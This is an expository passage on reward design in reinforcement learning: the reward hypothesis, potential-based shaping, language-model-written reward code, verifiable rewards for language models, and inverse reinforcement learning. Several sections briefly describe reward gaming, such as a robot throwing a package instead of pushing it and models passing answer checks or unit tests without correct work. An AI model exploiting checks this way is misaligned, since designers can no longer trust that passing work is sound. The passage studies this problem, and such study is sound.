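Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the designer's preferences. They consider preferences between possible histories, including gambles that lead to one history or another with given probabilities, and prove that a Markov reward can represent them exactly when they satisfy five conditions:

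- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

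The first four are the classical conditions for expected utility, and they already guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. The fifth turns the utility into a sum of rewards. If $t$ is a first step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than a fixed $\gamma$. A reward still exists without the fifth condition, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

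This helps separate the failures that designers can repair from those they can't. The two-action example violates the fifth condition because the value of an action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. Adding memory to the state fixes this. A reward machine with one state per direction would be enough for "always move in the same direction". Bowling and colleagues report that some goals that penalize risk have the same problem and can be fixed the same way.

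Limits on averages are harder to capture in a reward function because they violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants its robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping average daily damage at or below 1. Plan A makes 5 deliveries a day with damage of 1, and plan B makes 8 with damage of 2, so the company must choose A. Now suppose the robot stays in the garage on half of all days, chosen at random. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries with damage of 0.5, and plan B averages 4 with damage of 1. Both plans now meet the limit, so the company prefers B. No single reward function can represent both choices, which is a good reason for some safe-learning methods to measure safety separately from reward.

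The theory is fairly reassuring for supporters of written specifications. Most of the well-known failures disappear once the state includes the relevant history, which reward machines add systematically. But the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists for preferences that are already complete and consistent. It doesn't help a designer work out what those preferences are.

### Adding guidance without changing the goal

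The coffee robot receives no reward until it delivers the coffee, and a robot that moves at random may take a very long time to do that once. A bonus for collecting coffee rewards the robot earlier, but it can also change which policy is best. If the robot can put the cup back and pick it up again, a bonus of 0.45 per pickup, collected every second step with $\gamma = 0.9$, has a discounted total of about 2.4. A single delivery is worth at most 1, so the best policy is to stay at the coffee machine and keep picking up the cup and putting it back.

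Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is, and adds the following to the reward of every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)\bigr].$$

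Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, so the sum "telescopes" to its two ends:

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true in a task without an end if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because the first term shrinks to zero. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount. The ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

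In the coffee task, suppose the potential is 0.5 while the robot has coffee and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Step | Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot walks | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot picks up coffee | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Robot walks with coffee | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Robot delivers coffee | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Discounted total | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The total is unchanged, but the agent now gets its first useful signal at step 2. If it put the cup back one step after picking it up, it would lose 0.5, which after discounting exactly cancels the 0.45 it gained from the pickup.

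Parac and colleagues derive the potential from the reward machine, giving a higher potential to machine states that are fewer moves from success, which sped up learning on the coffee task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) instead show pairs of camera images to a small vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a potential function on the answers. Wrong answers can only slow learning when used in a potential, whereas they could teach the robot the wrong task if used directly as rewards, so the researchers could use a small, less accurate model. In simulated manipulation tasks, their method learned from fewer samples than an agent with only the sparse reward.

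The guarantee applies to the best policy over a whole episode. A planner that looks only $H$ steps ahead keeps the term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$, so the potential influences its choices, much as TD-MPC2's estimate of later reward does. This influence would improve the planner's choices if the potential is good, but could make them worse if it is bad.

### Reward code written by language models

Shaping still requires the designer to know what progress looks like. For a robot with many joints, writing a reward that leads to the right movement can take a lot of trial and error, and since 2023 researchers have passed much of this work to language models. Two early systems were Eureka and Text2Reward. Text2Reward gives the language model a compact description of the simulator in code, asks for a reward function that suits an instruction in plain English, and can revise it after a person comments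 on the result. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, its rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones or better. Eureka automates the revision:

1. The language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The system measures how well each policy performs the task and keeps the best candidate.
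4. The language model receives statistics from that training run, writes improved versions, and the loop repeats.

Eureka reports that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The loop produces ordinary code that returns a reward for any simulator state, so the reward is known in the strict sense.

Step 3 needs a measure of success, which a person supplies in Eureka. This measure can be much simpler than the reward, such as whether the box ended up within some distance of its target, but it can also miss part of the instruction. In a task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the instruction was for a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while staying in contact. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the goal.

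Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model watches videos of each trained policy, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. In one round, it detected the robot leaning on the box with its torso. The language model then rewrote the code so that moving the box forward earned a reward only while both hands touched it.

The table compares results on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, all simulated. "Success" is the benchmark's own check. "Alignment" is another AI model's rating of how well the videos match the instruction. Both run from 0 to 1.

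| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Detailed reward from the benchmark's designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | below 0.3 | below 0.1 |
| Success check alone | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, agents trained only on the success check mostly failed, even though the check specifies exactly when the task is complete. A correct specification may therefore help a learner very little if it gives no guidance. The comparison between RDA and Eureka depends more on the measure of quality. RDA did better on alignment, but it also used a vision-language model's ratings to choose its rewards, so a rating by a similar model may favor it. Eureka had the higher success rate on the humanoid tasks.

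RDA does not need a success measure inside its loop, but people still wrote the instructions, the simulator and the checks that tested the result. For each humanoid task, RDA ran 5 rounds and trained a policy for 10 million steps on each of 8 candidate rewards per round. That comes to 400 million steps, which is feasible only in a simulator. Lee and colleagues also report that subtasks can conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

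### Automatic checks for language models

Language models themselves now learn from written checks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the longer text, so the dynamics are known exactly, unlike in most control problems, and the hard part is the reward.

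A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of the finished answer, which typically pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 2 of 8 answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer scores about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more likely. If all 8 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, the same problem the coffee robot has before its first delivery.

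The simplest check, answer matching, compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution. It does not check the reasoning, so a model that reduces 16/64 to the correct answer, 1/4, by crossing out the two sixes earns full reward for a method that fails on almost every other fraction. A strict comparison can also reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

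Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they check its behavior only on those inputs. For example, a median function that fails on lists of even length can still pass if every test uses a list of odd length. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can also meet its functional requirements while being insecure, slow or hard to read. Compilation is an even weaker check, since a program that compiles may do the wrong thing on every input.

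Proof checkers such as Lean give the strongest certificate. They verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes establishes its formal statement for all cases. They can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. For example, Bowling and colleagues' theorem on the reward hypothesis has a Lean version. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the five conditions as written there, but people still have to judge whether those conditions describe what they mean by a goal.

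A model can pass all three checks without doing what the designer wanted, and training rewards it for finding ways to do so. A check still has an advantage over a learned judge because it applies the same rule throughout training, and a designer can read and correct that rule.

The larger limit is that many tasks have no such check. Even in software, where programs can test other programs, Masud and colleagues found that the available rewards vary widely between tasks.

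| Task | Main reward in the surveyed work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | Compilation and unit tests | Untested inputs and other qualities |
| Fixing an issue in a large code base | The project's tests | Tests are expensive to run |
| Completing a fragment of code | Similarity to existing code | The fragment often can't run |
| Describing code in words | Overlap with a reference text | Similar wording can be wrong |
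| Finding security flaws | Labels from annotated examples | No reliable test for security |

Some systems combine a check with a softer reward. Masud and colleagues describe one that rewards good reasoning only after the program has passed its tests, so that persuasive reasoning can't make up for a wrong result. Another adds a bonus for code whose structure resembles a reference solution, which gives the model some guidance before it first passes the tests. Such a bonus generally lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it is not a difference of potentials, and it could favor conventional-looking code over better code. For advice, essays and most conversation, there is no test to run, so developers rely on people's judgments or on another model that grades answers against a written rubric.

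## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Few people who drive well could write a reward function for driving, because it would need exact weights for speed, following distance, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for it. Their work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry led them to believe that this difficulty was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. They proposed having a person drive and a program work out the reward from the driving.

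Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, think that a reward carries over to new situations better than copied actions do. A memorized record of a driver's steering is of little use when the other cars are in different places, but the driver's preference for the right lane and for avoiding collisions still applies.

### The problem that Ng and Russell posed

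*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form in machine learning, which is to extract the reward function that observed, optimal behavior maximizes in a Markov decision process. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control.

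In the earlier one-step control problem, with weight $q$ on error and $\lambda$ on effort, such an observer can work out the ratio of the weights but not their size, because doubling both leaves the controller unchanged. If the controller removes half of the error, the two weights must be equal. If it removes 91%, $q$ must be about ten times $\lambda$.

With many states and steps, far more remains open. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. It is then the same whichever action the agent takes next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition. The demonstrated policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

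$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ under the demonstrated policy. It is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in them. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, because both sides are then zero. Ng and Russell identified this "degeneracy" as a key issue. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrated policy as clearly as possible from worse policies. This is a sensible rule, but the demonstrator may have had a different reward in mind.

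### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided much of this difficulty by aiming for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, whether or not they recovered the demonstrator's true reward.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. As with successor features, a policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every weight vector of length 1 or less, so the learner can nearly match the demonstrator's performance without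 knowing the weights.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

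At the end, a designer can pick an acceptable policy from the list, or the program can choose one at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. They also proved that, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's return with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

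$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $k$ is the number of features. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000. In practice they needed far less. Their driving experiment had 15 features and used a single two-minute demonstration of each driving style.

The experiment used a simulated highway where the learner's car was faster than all the others. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately dangerous. The table shows the share of time the car spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the learned policy.

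| Style | Collisions in demonstration | Collisions in learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

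The weights generally make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The fourth and fifth demonstrations have the same collision rate, but the learned weight is about ten times larger for the driver who was aiming at other cars. The researchers had no true reward to measure the results against, so they ran 30 rounds of the algorithm and then used their own judgment to select each policy by inspection.

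### The maximum-entropy method

Matching a demonstrator's averages does not determine how the agent should behave. Suppose a demonstrator spends 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the middle lane. A driver who changes lanes to overtake can have those averages, and so can a program that picks one lane at the start of each trip and stays in it.

Many probability distributions over paths can match the demonstrator's feature averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the averages require.

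Let $f_\tau$ be the feature totals of a path $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem, for deterministic dynamics, is to maximize

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the first constraint and $\nu$ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero:

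$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\tau + \nu = 0.$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau}}.$$

The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely.

To fit the weights, the algorithm maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths, $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\ln Z$ is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

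$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau,$$

the demonstrator's feature averages minus the model's. If the demonstrators use highways more than the model predicts, the weight on highways rises. The fit stops changing when the averages match. For deterministic dynamics, this problem has no false peaks, so gradient steps of a suitable size lead to the best fit.

Suppose 80% of drivers take route A and 20% take route B. The model requires

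$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{R_A - R_B} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4,$$

so route A's reward is higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Gradient steps reach the same answer. If both rewards start at zero, the model predicts 50% for A, and the gradient for A's reward is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. After a step of that size, the model predicts about 57%, the gradient falls to about 0.23, and the steps keep shrinking as the gap approaches 1.39.

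This calculation assumes a temperature of 1. With temperature $\eta$, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{R/\eta}$, and drivers with a higher temperature choose more randomly. The same 80/20 split implies a reward gap of about 2.77 at temperature 2 and 0.69 at temperature 0.5.

The example also shows how an inferred reward can carry over to a new setting. If A is ten minutes faster and nothing else about the routes matters, each extra minute lowers the reward by about 0.139. In another town, where one route is five minutes faster, the same reward gives a gap of 0.69 and a predicted split of about 67/33, without any observations of drivers there. But if A also avoids a toll, the first town's data can't separate the value of saving time from the value of avoiding the toll, and the prediction could be wrong.

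### Computing the averages on a real road network

A road network has far too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's averages in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes the combined attractiveness of all the continuations from each road segment, which gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin, follows those probabilities and adds up the expected visits to each segment. Multiplying the visits by each segment's features gives the averages in the gradient.

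Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by features such as speed limit, road type and the direction of turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. On 53.0% of the test trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven, compared with 46.6% of trips for a method that maximizes margins and 43.1% for a simple travel-time model.

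A third competitor, which reached 50.4%, assumed that drivers choose at each junction by comparing the best route available after each possible turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. This theory predicts that half of the drivers take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others. The maximum-entropy theory predicts a third for each. If drivers actually split 50/25/25, the competitor's theory would imply that the routes have equal rewards, while maximum entropy would imply that the separate route's reward is higher by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The rewards inferred from the same behavior therefore depend on the assumed theory of choice.

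Ziebart and colleagues handled random dynamics only approximately, by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behavior. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random dynamics more carefully. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation at the time.

### Adversarial methods

In large or continuous problems, even the two passes can be impractical. Adversarial methods avoid them by training a policy and a classifier, called a discriminator, against each other. The policy generates behavior, and the discriminator estimates whether a given piece of behavior came from the demonstrator or from the policy. Yu and colleagues describe how a particular form of discriminator turns this contest into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

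$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)},$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy generates the path and $R$ is the learned reward.

In the two-route example, suppose the policy still chooses A half the time. The best discriminator gives route A a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$ of being a demonstration and route B a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.5) \approx 0.29$. The policy improves its score by choosing A more often. Once it chooses A 80% of the time, the best discriminator gives both routes a probability of 0.5, and $e^{R}/Z$ matches the demonstrated shares.

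Comparing entire paths produces noisy estimates, so a method called AIRL compares single states and actions. At the end of training, its discriminator contains the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage includes the action's later consequences, so the immediate reward still has to be separated from them.

### What takes the place of a known reward

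Unlike PILCO, which needs a cost formula but can learn the dynamics, inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward but usually needs a simulator or a dynamics model. Each time the algorithm changes the reward, it has to find out how an agent with that reward would behave. Abbeel and Ng assume access to a program that finds the best policy for any reward, and they do not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics.

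An algorithm can also fit a dynamics model first and then use it to infer the reward. Cao and colleagues describe the simplest way to fit the model, which is to count how often each action in each state led to each next state. The resulting proportions converge to the true probabilities if every action keeps recurring in every state. A slightly random demonstrator will eventually try every action often enough, but a skilled one may take a very long time to do so. Good drivers almost never swerve toward a barrier, so their data contain little evidence of what happens after a swerve, even though the planning loop has to predict that outcome to account for why they don't swerve.

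Errors in the dynamics model end up in the reward. For a demonstrator with temperature $\eta$, the reward of an action satisfies

$$r(s,a) = \eta \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ is the value of each state, including the value of choosing randomly. Suppose that $\gamma$ is close to 1 and an action leads to a state worth 10 on 70% of attempts and to a state worth 4 on the rest, for an average of 8.2. If the model wrongly predicts the better state every time, it subtracts 10 instead of 8.2, and the inferred reward is 1.8 too low. The algorithm has mistaken a risk for a dislike. Planning with the same faulty model still reproduces the demonstrated behavior because the two errors cancel. They stop canceling when someone corrects the model or uses the reward elsewhere.

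A planner can evaluate a fitted reward model at any imagined state, so inverse reinforcement learning can supply the reward function that model-based policy search requires. That function may be inaccurate in states far from the demonstrations.

### Google Maps

The largest test of these methods so far is in route recommendation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for a road graph with about 200 million states, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all recorded while people were using navigation.

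Exact maximum-entropy training considers every possible path, which takes too much computation to be practical on this scale. Considering only the best path takes far less but works poorly when behavior is noisy. RHIP combines the two approaches. It treats drivers as choosing probabilistically among all paths for the next $H$ steps and assumes that they follow the best path after that. A horizon of ten steps gave the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with the standard maximum-entropy method. The researchers also split the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each, and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn. Even so, training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics chip, spread over a large cluster.

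They counted a recommendation as correct only if it exactly matched the route the driver took. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from about 43% with travel time and hand-tuned penalties to about 50% with the learned reward, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in selected cities, the gain was 24.1%. The table gives the results for nine metropolitan areas.

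| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate value for every link in the graph | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, neural network plus separate values | 50.3% | 55.6% |

This is strong evidence that demonstrations can improve on a reward that engineers wrote. The hand-tuned penalties made the two-wheeler routes slightly worse. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. With the largest reward model, RHIP beat the next-best inverse method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

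The results give less support to the idea that rewards carry over. More than half of the driving gain came from adding detail to the reward model, mostly a separate value for every link, and these values provide no information about roads that no one in the data has used. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. Some of the learned values corrected errors in the map rather than the researchers' assumptions about what drivers prefer. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment that canceled the mistaken penalty.

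Learning a reward still had a large practical advantage over learning a policy. A reward table needs one number for each state-action pair, while a policy that works for every destination needs a table of that size for each destination. Barnes and colleagues could compute and store the rewards once, then use a fast graph search to find the route for each request.

Unlike most applications, the project also had a known road network, plentiful demonstrations, and a hand-tuned reward from which to start training. Accuracy was measured by agreement with the routes people took, which may differ from the routes they would have preferred. Some people were probably following the navigation system's earlier suggestions. The researchers warn that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences, because noisy and poor routes remain in the data.

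### Carrying a reward to new objects

Robots rarely have millions of demonstrations, and a few examples can fit many intentions. If a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, a robot may learn to avoid laptops, even though the person wanted it to keep liquids away from electronics. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) address this by adding a language model to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They give the model descriptions of demonstrated behavior and of behavior the person did not prefer, and ask what intention explains the difference. When a new object appears, the system prompts the model again to check whether the object plays the same role under that intention as one in the training data. If so, the robot applies the reward it learned for the training object to the new one.

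In an example from the GIFT paper, someone demonstrates packing a paintbrush for an art class. A system that compares images would then pack a dish scrubber, which looks similar, and one that compares words would pack a toothbrush. GIFT infers that the person is packing art supplies and picks the molding clay. On four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, it consistently did better than methods based on visual or verbal similarity, and it also worked on a real robot arm.

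The reward carried over mostly because of the language model's general knowledge. The demonstrations alone fit "pack paintbrushes", "pack things with handles" and "pack art supplies" equally well as possible intentions. If the language model infers the wrong intention, the robot will apply the reward to the wrong objects.

Prior knowledge of the reward can also help a learner outperform its demonstrator. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats this as a central use of inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a designer may know only that collisions count against a driver. A policy that has fewer collisions than the demonstrator, and matches it in every other respect, is then better under any reward the demonstrator could have had.

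### What behavior leaves undetermined

A reward function is identifiable if the available data could determine it, up to differences that don't matter. More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily make a reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues ask what an observer could infer about the reward from perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature.

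Their answer is the formula used above to show how dynamics errors affect the reward. They prove that for any value function $v$, exactly one reward produces both $v$ and the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy gives 4 probabilities per state, but these must add up to 1, so it supplies only 30 independent numbers. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state's value.

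The free part, $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, has the form of potential-based shaping, averaged over the next state. Adding shaping to a reward doesn't change the best policy, so an observer of the policy can't tell whether the reward includes shaping.

Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction, where the left road leads to a café and the right road to an empty parking lot. The driver's reward could be 4 points for reaching the café or 4 points for turning left. With no discounting, both rewards give the same total for each turn, so they predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ only if the dynamics change, for example if roadworks switch the two roads so that the right turn leads to the café. The driver would then turn right under the first reward and left under the second.

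The scale of the reward often can't be inferred from demonstrations either. If the demonstrator is optimal, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change its behavior. If the demonstrator is slightly random, an observer can infer the ratio of reward to temperature, as in the 80/20 example, but can't determine the scale without knowing the temperature.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider it superficial that a reward's scale and any added constant are ambiguous, because rewards that differ only in these ways represent the same preferences in any environment. They call ambiguities like the one at the junction "experimental", because an observer could resolve them by watching the demonstrator in other environments.

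### When rationality is unknown as well

The results so far assume a known rule for how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer might want to learn this rule from behavior too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can never determine both the rule and the rewards.

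They call the rule a planner: a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The observer sees the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits, because there is always a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Three extreme explanations fit any behavior:

- the person has no preferences and simply acts this way;
- the person's reward is 1 for whatever action they take, and they maximize it perfectly;
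- the person's reward is −1 for whatever action they take, and they minimize it perfectly.

Any sensible explanation can be reversed in the same way. In the two-route example, the drivers would split 80/20 if they preferred A by 1.39 points and mostly chose the route they preferred, but also if they preferred B by 1.39 points and tended to choose the route they liked less. Watching them in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same predictions everywhere.

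Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three extreme explanations are never much longer than the shortest full explanation, because any full explanation determines the policy, and a few lines of code turn a policy into one of the extreme pairs. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

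That last step is the least certain, and the researchers call it a conjecture. They support it with qualitative arguments, such as the finding that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently. The comparison also depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. But the sign reversal alone shows that simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite.

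Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, that do not come from the observed behavior. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. The maximum-entropy method also makes a normative assumption, that better paths are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems, but their result shows that this success depends on an assumption that more behavioral data can't confirm.

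### Replies to the problem of identifiability

One reply is to observe the demonstrator in different conditions. At the junction, one observation after the roadworks is enough. If the driver now turns right, the café was the reason. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that demonstrator's unknown state values, and the two formulas must agree. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The equations can still be sensitive to small errors, so two very similar environments may not help much in practice.

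A deadline can have a similar effect. No future rewards remain on the last step, so behavior near the deadline helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues give precise conditions for this, including that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows any reward for the final state.

Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose any environment needs only a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states to infer the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the more common case, in which the observer has to use whatever demonstrators are available. Road networks seem favorable for this, because drivers going to different destinations have different reasons to use the same road. All of this work assumes that the reward stays the same, which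 is plausible for one person's taste in routes over a few weeks but less so across different people.

Another reply is that much of the ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares the differences between rewards that a learner can't detect from a given source of data with the differences that don't affect the intended use. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy, the learner can use any of them. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is similar, since it ensures good performance even if the learner doesn't recover the true reward.

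This reply works best when the agent will act in the same environment as the demonstrator. At the junction, both rewards work equally well until the roads change. But supporters of inverse reinforcement learning prefer inferring rewards to copying actions largely because rewards should still work after such a change, and the remaining ambiguity can matter in that case. A designer who expects the environment to change therefore needs demonstrations from varied conditions, or prior knowledge of the kind GIFT takes from a language model.

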